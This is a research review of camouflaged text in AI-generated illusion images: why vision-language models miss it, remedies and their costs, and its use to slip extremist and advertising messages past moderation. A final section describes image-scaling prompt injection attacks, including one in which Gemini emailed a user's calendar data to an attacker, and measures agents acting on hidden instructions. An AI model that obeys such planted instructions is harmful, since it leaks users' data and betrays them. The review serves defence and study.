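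The pictures are also hard for people to read, which is another reason to doubt the original scores. The two people who were allowed to squint at HC-Bench read 35.7% of the texts, so a model that read all of them would have read nearly three times as many. Liu and colleagues also measured how well shrinking works at different conditioning strengths, using 3,000 new pictures that hide four-letter words and non-words. With 40-pixel thumbnails, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 9.1% at strength 1.0, 68.8% at 1.5 and 82.9% at 2.0.

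HC-Bench uses strengths of 1.2 to 1.4, and its texts include long, rare words and several scripts. Scores above 90% at those strengths would be surprising, because an easier task at strength 2.0 produced 82.9%. The two sets come from different versions of the generator, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The same doubt applies to the 74.1% that Xu and colleagues report for VACoT. That score seems to cover two questions per picture. If one question in each pair named the hidden text and VACoT always answered it correctly, then VACoT read only 27 of the 56 texts unaided.

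### Several filtered copies at once

Hidden letters vary in size, so a single thumbnail may not suit them all. Tu and colleagues designed SMSP (strategy of multi-scale perception) to give a model several copies of the image that suit different letter sizes. It needs no training.

1. A program splits the picture into stripe patterns and deletes every pattern finer than a chosen cut-off. This imitates squinting.
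2. The program turns the remaining patterns back into a picture, shrinks it and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas as large as the original. This imitates stepping back.
3. It repeats both steps with three pairs of settings, from harsh to mild.
4. The model receives the original and the three copies together, with a prompt explaining that all four are views of the same image and contain the same hidden text.

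For the harshest copy, the cut-off in a 1,000-pixel picture is 6 cycles per image, and for the mildest it is 25. Tu and colleagues chose these two values by trial on the largest and smallest characters, and set the middle one by geometric interpolation:

middle cut-off = √(6 × 25) ≈ 12 cycles per image

They also tested what each copy contributes by giving Qwen3-VL-8B the original and only that copy. The table shows the percentage of camouflaged characters the model read.

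| Copy added to the original | Cut-off (cycles per image) | Width after shrinking | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 6 | 100 pixels | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Middle | 12 | 200 pixels | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Mild | 25 | 400 pixels | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| All three | | | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

No single copy works well for every letter size, and arithmetic suggests why. A character 150 pixels wide takes up 15% of the picture's width, so the harsh copy keeps at most 0.9 cycles of detail across it, too few to form a letter. A 600-pixel character keeps up to 3.6 cycles. The mild copy keeps about 3.8 cycles across the small character but 15 across the large one, enough to show a lot of scenery inside the strokes. After shrinking, the large character in the harsh copy and the small character in the mild copy are both 60 pixels wide. Together, the three copies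 therefore give the model a similar view of almost any letter.

A fixed filter can lower a model's score on some images. In 2024, Rostamkhani and colleagues proposed blurring the picture and converting it to greyscale. This raised GPT-4o's score on hidden animals from 34.9% to 84.0%, but GPT-4o still misread 76.4% of the hidden character strings, down from 90.3%. When Tu and colleagues applied a similar filter to IlluChar, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on medium characters in scenes rose from 6.4% to 81.9%, while its score on small characters in noise fell from 48.7% to 17.1%.

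With SMSP, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on all of IlluChar's camouflaged pictures rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. The commercial models gained less on the realistic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.6%, GPT-5.2 50.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.9%, all far below the 99% that people scored. SMSP's extra copies of each picture nearly tripled the input for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 1,023 tokens to 2,949, and increased the time per picture from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

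The 84% also depends on favourable conditions. The prompt told the model that the picture hid something and what type of text it was. Every IlluChar picture contains characters, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would invent text in an ordinary photograph. SMSP did far worse on HC-Bench, where Liu and colleagues got a text score of 10.7% with one question and 42.9% with another, so its performance depends heavily on the wording.

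### Seven views and a generous score

Chen and Soydaner report 98.2% on HC-Bench for Qwen2-VL-2B, the small model that failed with thumbnails. They asked it about seven versions of each picture separately and counted the picture as solved if any version produced a valid answer. A moderation system using this method would get up to seven different answers and have no way to identify the correct one.

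The effect of this rule can be large. If each version independently produced a valid answer with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)⁷

With p = 0.44, the result is 98%. Real versions of a picture aren't independent, so 44% isn't an estimate of how well the model reads each version. But a model that reads rather unreliably could still get a near-perfect score under this rule.

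Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, taking the most common of the seven answers as the model's reply. On hidden outlines of objects, that reply was right for 19.4% of pictures, but at least one of the seven answers was right for 45.1%. For words, the figures were 23.0% and 43.0%. A better way of choosing among the answers might recover some of that difference.

### Recovering the hidden picture first

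Liu and colleagues' own method, ControlTrace, replaces hand-chosen filters with a small neural network. They trained it on 9,600 generated pictures, each paired with its conditioning image. From a new picture, the network estimates the conditioning image, and a VLM then reads that estimate. This added only 7.4 milliseconds to the VLM's processing time per picture.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the reader, ControlTrace identified 60.2% of the hidden outlines, compared with 33.3% for SMSP. The two were about level on words, at 61.6% for ControlTrace and 63.4% for SMSP. ControlTrace did better on the faintest words and SMSP on the clearest.

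The network seems to have learned patterns specific to the generator that made its training pictures. When Liu and colleagues tested it on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different ControlNet, it identified 4.8% of the outlines, while SMSP identified 22.6%. When the generator is unknown, a filter may be more useful than a network that works well on only one generator, even if the filter works poorly on all of them.

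### Training a model to read the original

Each of these methods alters the picture every time someone uses the model. Peng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-9B to read camouflaged text from the original picture alone. Their method, Squint OPSD, is named after on-policy self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers with a copy of itself as the teacher.

The copy, called the teacher, stays frozen. It receives the original picture, a copy shrunk to an eighth of its width and height, and the correct text. The student receives only the original picture and writes a transcription. At each step of that transcription, the teacher and the student each assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

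JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M), weighted by P. Suppose the next character is an 8 and the only alternative is a 6. If the teacher gives the 8 a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 0.40 bits. It falls to zero when the two agree. The student also learns from the probability the teacher gives the 6, which helps indicate which characters look alike. Training on the correct answer alone would treat every wrong character as equally wrong.

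Peng and colleagues used 5,905 training examples. About 3,500 were synthetic pictures, more than 1,200 of which had no text to report, and the rest were ordinary reading tasks and questions about images. The trained model scored 88.6 on SquintBench, 15 to 16 points higher than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate transcriptions.

The teacher needs both the correct text and the shrunken copy. The student scored 41.8 when the teacher received only the text alongside the original picture, and 54.7 when it received only the shrunken copy. Peng and colleagues also kept the correct text but replaced the shrunken copy with one from a different picture. The student still scored 78.6, only ten points below the full method, so most of the benefit doesn't come from the details of the matching copy.

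In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues took the 123 pictures for which the untrained model had wrongly reported no text, and stopped each answer just before that decision. A teacher given only the correct text still ranked "no text" first in 106 cases, while a teacher also given the shrunken copy did so in five. The shrunken copy may work partly by making the teacher treat the picture as one that contains writing.

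On HC-Bench, the trained model read 44.6% of the texts from the original pictures, up from 1.8%. That is half its SquintBench score, but the two people read only 35.7%, so the lower score is probably due in part to HC-Bench's pictures being hard to read. But the model did worse than people on the character strings from the 2024 benchmark, where the pictures are clearer. Its word error rate was 67.0%, about twice the 31.9% that people scored.

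The same training method helped InternVL 3.5-8B much more than Ministral 3-3B. It raised InternVL's score on SquintBench from 12.1 to 73.4 but Ministral's only from 6.9 to 12.5, while ordinary fine-tuning took Ministral to 48.1. The method did poorly on Ministral because the teacher model often failed to repeat the correct text even when that text was in its input. In one case, the teacher described a book when the answer was the name "Megan Kelley Hall".

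Tu and colleagues had less success with training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500 IlluChar pictures, which raised its score on the remaining pictures only from 11.6% to 22.9% and barely helped with other kinds of hidden content. They conclude that training alone can't reliably fix the problem. The SquintBench results show that this is too pessimistic, at least for training that updates the whole model, including the vision encoder, where most of the weakness seems to lie.

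### What the remedies cost in ordinary reading

A remedy for misreading camouflaged text is of limited use if it makes a model worse at reading invoices and charts. Peng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on AI2D (questions about diagrams), DocVQA (questions about documents) and OCRBench (text-reading tasks scored out of 1,000).

| Method | SquintBench | AI2D | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
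| No change | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
| Shrunken copy added to every picture | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 728 |
| Squint OPSD | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

Squint OPSD has the best score on camouflaged text and does much less damage than ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered the DocVQA score by 31 points. But it still increased the points lost on DocVQA from 4.1 to 7.0 out of 100, a rise of about 70% that a company processing millions of documents would notice.

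Adding a shrunken copy needs no training, but it cut the diagram score by 34 points. SMSP also adds copies, but it lowered scores on ordinary question answering only slightly. In Tu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 47.5% to 46.5% on SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge, and from 71.0% to 68.0% on MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning. The prompts may explain the difference, because SMSP's prompt describes how its four images are related, while Peng and colleagues added the second picture without changing the prompt. Their model may have treated it as a separate image. The two studies also used different models and tests.

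The model needs the original image as well as the filtered copies. When Tu and colleagues gave it only the three filtered copies, it scored 5.0% on SimpleVQA and 25.5% on MMStar. To read ordinary print, the model needs the same fine detail that hides a camouflaged word.

Shrinking or blurring the pictures can lower a trained model's score. Peng and colleagues' trained model scored 88.6 on the original SquintBench pictures and 49.6 on copies shrunk to one-eighth size. The 2024 blur filter lowered a trained CLIP model's score on hidden animals from 94.4% to 88.7%. A model that has learned to read the originals may rely on detail that shrinking or blurring removes.

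### What a fair replication would need

A replication of the shrinking result should start with the models that produced it. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 are openly available, so researchers could run them on the same 56 pictures and record scores for the direct question and the follow-up separately. If the direct-question scores stay above 90%, newer models are worse at reading thumbnails. If they fall to around 30%, the follow-up explains most of the conflict.

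As a control in the follow-up, researchers should also ask about words that aren't in the picture and include scenes with no text, so that a tendency to answer yes shows up as errors. For each picture, they should publish the thumbnail, its size after the model resizes it, and the number of visual tokens. They should choose the thumbnail size using separate pictures and count one answer per picture.

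The test should also have people read the same originals and thumbnails, because a model's miss doesn't show a gap if people can't read the word either. It also needs more than 56 texts. At that size, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is too wide to separate most of the methods in this comparison.

Some of the hidden strings should be non-words. When Liu and colleagues made 1,500 pictures with anagrams in place of real words, the score for shrinking fell by 34.8 points. So some of the apparent reading is probably guessing a likely word from a few visible letters, which doesn't help with a web address or a phone number.

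## Using the gap to slip messages past automated moderation

Extremists and advertisers already use illusion images to hide messages that people can read but automated moderation usually misses. Researchers have found such images on several social platforms and in the traffic of a working moderation system, but none has estimated how common they are. In tests, off-the-shelf systems catch few of them. Detectors trained for the purpose catch most, but the best results are for messages their developers already knew about. False alarms are the main obstacle to running these detectors on ordinary pictures.

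### Cases found on real platforms

*For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023), an early report from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), examined AI-generated hate memes on the forum 4chan. Ordinary-looking scenes contained antisemitic caricatures, Nazi symbols and slogans, and users posted instructions and urged others to join in. Cauberghs writes that the messages "often go unnoticed" and work as an inside joke for people who know what to look for.

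*Propaganda for Fun*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), describes similar images on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. ADL is a US organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. Some of the images hide a symbol or caricature, and others hide words, such as a call for mass deportation posted on TikTok. In April 2024, a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which had an image of Hitler hidden in a mountain range. The rental company apologised, saying the messages were "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". ADL doesn't say whether those filters were software or staff. It says offline use is not yet widespread.

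These cases show that people make and share the images, but they are weaker evidence that the images get past automated moderation. 4chan and Gab remove comparatively little, so finding an image there doesn't show whether it could evade detection. The posts on X and TikTok are more informative, but ADL doesn't report whether any automated system checked them or how long they stayed up.

Peng and colleagues give better evidence, because web domains and contact details hidden in their SquintBench pictures got past the reviewing model of a working moderation system. In the examples the paper reproduces, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 also answered that the picture contained no text.

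Sellers probably hide text this way to move customers to a website or chat group that the platform doesn't control. *Xuanwu* (2026), a report on an industrial moderation model, describes a different method with the same aim. Someone had hidden a handwritten contact code in a product poster full of printed text, and the model flagged it as an attempt to lead customers off the platform. So camouflaged text is one of several tricks that sellers use to evade text detection, and they have a financial reason to keep trying new ones.

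### How much the systems miss

In 2025, Qu and colleagues tested whether automated moderation catches hateful messages hidden in illusion images. They generated 1,860 pictures from 62 messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 images of symbols) and kept the 1,571 in which annotators could make out the message. They then ran these pictures through six moderation classifiers, which label a picture as safe or unsafe, and asked nine VLMs whether each picture contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content.

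The best classifier flagged 20.9% of the pictures with hidden words and 24.5% of those with hidden symbols. The best VLM, prompted to work through the picture step by step, flagged 10.2% and 9.0%.

As a control, the researchers also gave each system the 62 messages in plain form, with no scene around them, to measure how much of the failure comes from camouflage. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged by the six classifiers and two of the VLMs, which answered without step-by-step instructions.

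| System | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |
| Q16 (open-source classifier) | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft's multimodal classifier | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
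| Google's SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft's image classifier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o flagged every plain message and almost none of the hidden ones. It scored perfectly on the plain messages partly because Qu and colleagues had used it to discard any of their 70 candidate messages that it didn't consider hateful. Gemini 2 wasn't used in that selection and shows nearly the same drop, so the selection doesn't explain the drop. These models recognised the plain messages as hateful and missed the hidden ones because of the camouflage.

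Among the commercial classifiers, OpenAI's flagged one of the 23 slurs and phrases in plain lettering, and Google's flagged none. A system that misses a slur in plain lettering will miss it in a street scene too, so these low scores are little evidence of how well the camouflage works. Some of the classifiers also weren't designed for the task. OpenAI's had no separate category for hateful images, for example, so the researchers counted any "unsafe" result as a detection. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, which may have changed their products since.

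Q16 did best on hidden messages, but it may have been reacting to the surface scenes rather than the words. It flagged 23.4% of the pictures whose hidden words annotators saw immediately and 19.1% of those whose words they found only with help. The difference should be larger if Q16 was reading the words. Some of the scenes, such as damaged buildings, may have looked unsafe in themselves.

The VLMs also failed on harmless images, so reluctance to discuss hateful material does not explain their failures. Qu and colleagues asked the models to name what was hidden, and included 260 harmless pictures that hid a digit. The best model, Gemini 2, identified 9.5% of the digits.

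Newer models did no better in a test from April 2026. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 pictures from their SmuggleBench collection, with harmful text blended into generated scenes. GPT-5 classified 99.5% of them as safe and transcribed the text in 0.3%. The other five classified between 95.5% and 99.0% as safe.

SmuggleBench has no plain-text control, so it doesn't measure how much of the failure is due to camouflage. Other parts of the benchmark suggest that reading isn't the only problem. In one group of 100 pictures, the text was easier for models to read, but its setting made it look innocent. GPT-5 transcribed the text in 58% of these pictures but classified 99% of them as safe.

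*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes generated images that evaded automated detection despite overt hateful content and recognisable references to hate groups. If models read camouflaged text better, moderation would have one less weakness, but a platform could still miss much of the same material when it isn't disguised.

### Whether the audience notices

Qu and colleagues' annotators overlooked most of the hidden words at first, even though they knew which messages to look for. Someone scrolling through a feed without that knowledge would presumably miss more. By this argument, a message hidden well enough to fool a moderator is also hidden from most readers, which limits the damage.

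Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, showed six posts each to 114 people who didn't know there was anything to find, and asked whether each post was harmful. In two of the six, the arrangement of the scene formed a word. Phone users judged 71.4% of those posts harmful, and desktop users 64.4%. Four other people, who searched the pictures deliberately, found 95.8% of the words. Twelve VLMs recognised between 0% and 2.1% of words formed this way, although most of them read the same text well in plain black on white.

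If two-thirds of unprepared viewers get the message, the sender loses only about a third of the audience by hiding it. But that figure is probably too high for ordinary browsing, because each picture also carried visible text that gave viewers a reason to look for a missing word. All six posts were also harmful, so a participant who was suspicious of everything would have scored 100%, and judging a post harmful doesn't prove that someone read the hidden word.

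A hidden message didn't need to be faint to get past the VLMs in the 2025 test. Of the 248 pictures whose hidden words annotators saw straight away, GPT-4o flagged 5.3% and Gemini 2 flagged 7.2%. Against systems like these, a sender could keep the message easy to read and still avoid detection most of the time, which weakens the argument that senders must lose readers to hide a message.

Platforms act on user reports as well as automated checks, so a viewer who sees a slur in a picture of a forest can report it even if the software missed it. Reporting works less well when the message reaches mainly people who share the sender's views or customers looking for an illegal service, because few of them have a reason to complain.

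How much low visibility matters therefore depends on what the sender wants. A slogan meant to persuade strangers fails if most of them see only a landscape. An advertiser who hides a web address in a profile photo may need only a few curious readers, and can put the same address in many pictures.

### How common the images are

None of this research measures what share of pictures on any platform contains camouflaged text. Cauberghs and ADL describe examples without counting them. Peng and colleagues' 1,076 pictures show that the practice goes well beyond a few posts, but they don't report how many pictures the moderation system reviewed or over what period, so the problem could be widespread on a small service or rare on a very large one.

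Li, Ma and colleagues nearly had the data for an estimate. They collected on the order of a million possible examples of smuggled text from the open web, grouped the images by appearance and topic, and identified nine techniques. One technique is blending text into AI-generated scenes, but they don't report how many images used each technique.

The benchmark's pictures for seven of the techniques came from the web. The scenes with blended text were generated for the benchmark to allow precise control over how visible the message was, so the use of generated scenes doesn't show that real examples were scarce.

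A platform could measure the rate by having people inspect a random sample of its pictures, each both at full size and as a thumbnail. Counting only the pictures that users report or a model flags would miss the ones that successfully evade moderation. The sample would have to be large, since a rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about ten examples in 100,000 pictures.

### Detection and false alarms

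Simple image processing helps existing systems catch many more hidden messages. Qu and colleagues blurred each picture and then applied histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values so that faint differences become stronger. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

Those rates cover only hateful pictures, so a system that flagged every picture would score 100%. The gains could mean that processing made the pictures easier to judge correctly, or only that it made them look more suspicious.

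Many pictures with hidden content are harmless. Vice reported in September 2023 that pictures made with the same technique had gone viral, including one of cats arranged to spell out a phrase. A detector that reacts to any hidden word would flag these too. Cauberghs raises the further difficulty of distinguishing a deliberate message from pareidolia, the tendency to see familiar shapes in random patterns.

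Chen and Soydaner built harmless look-alikes into their 2026 test, which mixes hateful pictures with pictures that hide digits. They score detectors by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful pictures flagged + share of harmless pictures passed) ÷ 2

A system that flags everything catches every hateful message and wrongly flags every harmless image, for a score of 50%. Some of the fixed filters, which scored no higher than about 60%, exposed more of the hateful messages but also produced more false alarms.

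That result doesn't contradict GPT-4o's 70%, because this test passed the filtered images to a CLIP encoder that hadn't been trained for the task. It is unknown how often GPT-4o would flag a harmless digit after the same processing.

Chen and Soydaner's own detector, Adaptive View Retrieval, is the system that weights seven versions of a picture. It compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It works in four steps:

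1. A program makes the seven versions, three of which separate the foreground from the background. It does the same for every reference image in the library.
2. A CLIP encoder turns each version into a vector.
3. A small network decides how much weight each version should get for this particular picture. The detector then scores every library entry by how closely its versions match the picture's.
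4. A separate classifier uses the weighted vectors to decide whether the hidden content is hateful.

The score for library entry j is

score(j) = τ × Σₖ αₖ (xₖ · mⱼₖ)

where xₖ is the vector for version k of the picture, mⱼₖ is the vector for the same version of the library entry, and αₖ is the weight. The constant τ scales all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order.

Suppose the network gives the blurred copy a weight of 0.8 and the original 0.2. If a slur matches the blurred copy at 0.7 and the original at 0.1, its score before scaling is 0.58. A digit that matches them at 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.38, so the detector chooses the slur.

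Adaptive View Retrieval flagged 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. It scored 79.5% using only the original picture and 89.1% using all seven versions at equal weight, so most of the improvement came from having several versions. The learned weighting added about four points, not much more than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across training runs.

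The detector made 58 errors on 1,170 test pictures. It missed 41 hateful pictures, mostly ones with faint symbols, and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. These counts and the percentages imply that only about 180 of the test pictures were harmless. All of the harmless pictures hid digits, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag ordinary photographs or art that hides a harmless word.

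The detector's reliance on a library is a more basic limit. Moderators can add a new slur or symbol without retraining the system, which suits hate speech with a known vocabulary. But the detector did worse on families of symbols that weren't in its training data, and it can't transcribe an unfamiliar string. Advertisers can change a web address or phone number whenever they like, so no library could keep up with the messages in Peng and colleagues' pictures. Catching those messages requires a model that can read arbitrary text, such as one trained with Squint OPSD.

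The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, argues in *Generative Hate* that AI can help spread hateful images of this kind but can't help detect them. That is roughly true of off-the-shelf systems, but not of detectors trained for the task. The best of the CLIP classifiers that Qu and colleagues retrained was right 93.8% of the time. Qu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test messages out of the training set, so the classifier may have learned to recognize particular slurs and symbols.

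Training can also help a model read the words themselves. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its recognition of words formed by scenes rose from 0.5% to 89.3%, while its scores on a general test barely changed. But every post in the benchmark was harmful, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

Li, Ma and colleagues trained the same model on half of SmuggleBench and an equal number of safe pictures from the web, then tested it on the other half. The share of scenes with blended text that it wrongly judged safe fell from 97.0% to 15.4%, but it transcribed the text in only 9.0% of these scenes. Its false alarms on safe pictures rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. The researchers infer that the model had mostly learned what such pictures look like rather than how to read them. If so, it would probably flag a harmless hidden word as readily as a threat.

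An 8.2% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when harmful pictures are rare. The share of flags that are correct is

correct flags = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of pictures with a harmful hidden message, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 contains such a message and a platform checks a million pictures. The trained model would catch about 846 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 82,000 others, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. The untrained model would catch 30 and wrongly flag about 16,000.

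The true proportion of harmful pictures is unknown, and if it were lower, an even smaller share of flags would be correct. Automatic removal would be hard to justify at these error rates. A platform could instead send flagged pictures to a second check, in which a model trained to read camouflaged text transcribes the message or a person looks at a smaller copy. Chen and Soydaner also recommend human oversight, and their system can show a reviewer which version of the picture it relied on and which library entry it matched.

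## When models read text that people miss

Camouflaged text is a poor way to give an AI model secret instructions, because the model can't follow text it can't read. An image-scaling attack hides text from people instead, using an image that looks harmless at full size but shows readable text once software shrinks it for the model. Researchers have used such an image to make Google's Gemini send a user's calendar data to an outside address. Systems that shrink pictures to catch camouflaged text could be open to a similar attack, though no published experiment appears to have measured this risk.

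### Why camouflaged text makes a poor command

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or a photograph, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. To work secretly through an image, the instruction has to be readable by the model and go unnoticed by the person. Camouflaged text tends to fail on both counts, because people can usually read it once they look for it and models usually can't.

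Models that can read an instruction don't always follow it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test using a picture of a tiger with ordinary, visible text on it, including an instruction not to describe the image. Every model could report the text when asked, but only the larger ones, such as LLaVA-72B and GPT-4o, followed the instructions.

Text that a model can read but is too faint for people to see is more useful to an attacker than text that only people can read. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, July 2026) reports on InkJect, a demonstration by the AI security company DeepKeep. An image that looked blank to people carried an instruction that could make a model create an extra administrator account. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, July 2026) reports that a harmless-looking image file could lead AI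 coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

### Text that appears only in the shrunken copy

Image-scaling attacks don't need pale letters, because the text appears only when the picture is shrunk. The technique is older than today's VLMs. According to *Adversarial Preprocessing*, by Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), the shrunken copy must match a picture the attacker has chosen, and the full-size file must look like a harmless original. In one example, a photograph of a cat becomes a photograph of a dog when the TensorFlow software library shrinks it.

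The early targets were image classifiers, many of which accepted only images of a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports attacks that caused obvious misclassifications in image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent. The attack exploits the software that resizes an image before the model receives it, so it doesn't depend on how the model was trained, and a more accurate classifier would only recognise the hidden image more reliably.

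### Aliasing in a row of nine pixels

Suppose that a program shrinks a row of nine pixels to three. The numbers below give brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| | First three pixels | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size row | 200, 20, 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 20, 200 |
| Shrunk by keeping the middle pixel of each group | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Shrunk by averaging each group | 140 | 200 | 140 |

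The first method turns two dark specks into a bold pattern of dark, light, dark. It skips six of the nine pixels, so anyone who controls the other three can determine the whole copy. Averaging weakens the pattern because each dark pixel counts for only a third of its group.

The advantage is larger in two dimensions. Suppose a program shrinks a picture eightfold by keeping one pixel from each 8 × 8 block. If it keeps the single dark pixel among 63 light ones, the output pixel is dark. With light pixels at a brightness of 200 and the dark one at 20, the block's average is (63 × 200 + 20) ÷ 64, or about 197, almost the same as its neighbours' 200. From a normal distance, a person sees something close to that average.

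This effect is called aliasing. Trail of Bits, a security firm, compares it to someone grabbing at a patterned ribbon as it runs past. If the person grabs too seldom, the pieces suggest a pattern the ribbon doesn't have. With fewer than two samples per cycle, fine detail can turn into false coarse detail. If a texture repeats every 9 pixels and the program keeps every eighth pixel, each sample lands one pixel earlier in the cycle than the last, so the samples repeat only after nine steps, or 72 pixels of the original. A texture as fine as the wall of leaves would then look about as coarse as its lettering.

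Most resizing methods fall between keeping one pixel and averaging them all. They take a weighted average within a small window, then move the window by a step equal to the shrinking factor. Quiring and colleagues found that when the step is larger than the window, the program ignores the pixels in between. In their example, only three of nine pixels affect the result. In an eightfold reduction with a window two pixels wide, about one pixel in 16 affects it, since (2 ÷ 8)² = 1/16. The researchers call the attack targeted aliasing, and confirmed the weakness in some of the resizing methods of three widely used libraries (OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow).

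### Attacks on deployed assistants

A fooled AI assistant may act on the text it reads, rather than just giving a wrong label as a classifier would. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes attacks on Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and programming interface, on Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers), on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, a non-Google AI agent.

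In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a picture that looked harmless. The tool shrank it, and the smaller copy contained an instruction. Gemini then used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool showed no preview, so the user couldn't see the instruction. Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size picture, in which the instruction wasn't visible.

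The theft also depended on the Zapier connection's default settings, which approved every action without asking the user. With a confirmation step, the user would at least have seen a request to send calendar data to a stranger. The post shows that the attack worked on these products in August 2025, but it reports no success rates and no test of whether people notice anything odd in the full-size pictures.

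Neither the post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, a news report about it, includes a reply from Google or Genspark. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes more general protections for Gemini, including checks on suspicious web addresses and a filter that stops Gemini from displaying images from external links. These protections block one way for data to leak, but they might not have stopped the calendar theft, in which the data left through a tool the user had connected.

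The first academic follow-up, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), is weak evidence. It reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of a method that repeatedly alters images in response to Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but its summary gives 84.5%. Zeeshan and Satti tested 20 images on one model and had no people look at the results. They call the alterations imperceptible, but the average change works out at about 18 brightness levels out of 255 for one version and 22 for the other, which many viewers would probably notice.

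### The two directions compared

| | Camouflaged text | Image-scaling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | in the coarse layout of the full-size picture | only in the shrunken copy |
| Who can read it | people, if they look for it | the model that receives the copy |
| Who is deceived | the model or the moderation system | the person who supplies or approves the image |
| What the sender gains | a message reaches human readers | influence over a model's answer or actions |
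| Effect of a different resizing method | small, if the copy is small enough | can remove the text |
| Who needs a different view | the model, which needs a coarser copy | the person, who needs to see the model's copy |

Illusion images and image-scaling attacks both change when software shrinks them, but only the attack exploits a flaw in the shrinking, so careful averaging largely removes its text. Blurring the picture first would therefore disrupt the attack but make the words in an illusion image easier to read.

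### What an extra view lets in

When a system deliberately gives a model a small copy of a camouflaged picture, the hidden words become legible, whether they are an advertiser's web address or an instruction to the model. A system that used both a large and a small copy of a two-layer image from *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* would get both phrases, but could not tell from the picture which one the user meant it to see.

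Zhao, Ji and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026). They used a ControlNet to blend instructions into textured scenes, then asked four commercial models to describe 300 of these pictures and report any text. They counted an attack as successful only if the model missed the instruction at 512 pixels and recovered it from a smaller copy.

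| Width of the smaller copy | Average success across the four models |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.8% |
| 128 pixels | 17.7% |
| 224 pixels | 6.9% |
| 336 pixels | 5.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the danger is mostly limited to extreme shrinking. Few assistants would reduce a picture to 64 pixels by default, and Qwen3.5-9B enlarges files that small. But the remedies for camouflaged text deliberately shrink pictures, sometimes to 100 pixels or less. A moderation system that adopts such a remedy would create the condition this attack needs, which is otherwise rare.

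Zhao and colleagues also placed the pictures in web pages and had two AI agents use them. The agents noticed the hidden text more often than they did in a baseline set of pictures, but reading more of it didn't often lead to harmful actions. The table compares the two sets.

| Agent and pictures | Noticed the instruction | Noticed it and acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | 37.3% | 2.3% |
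| Gemini 3 Flash, new pictures | 67.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, new pictures | 30.3% | 3.7% |

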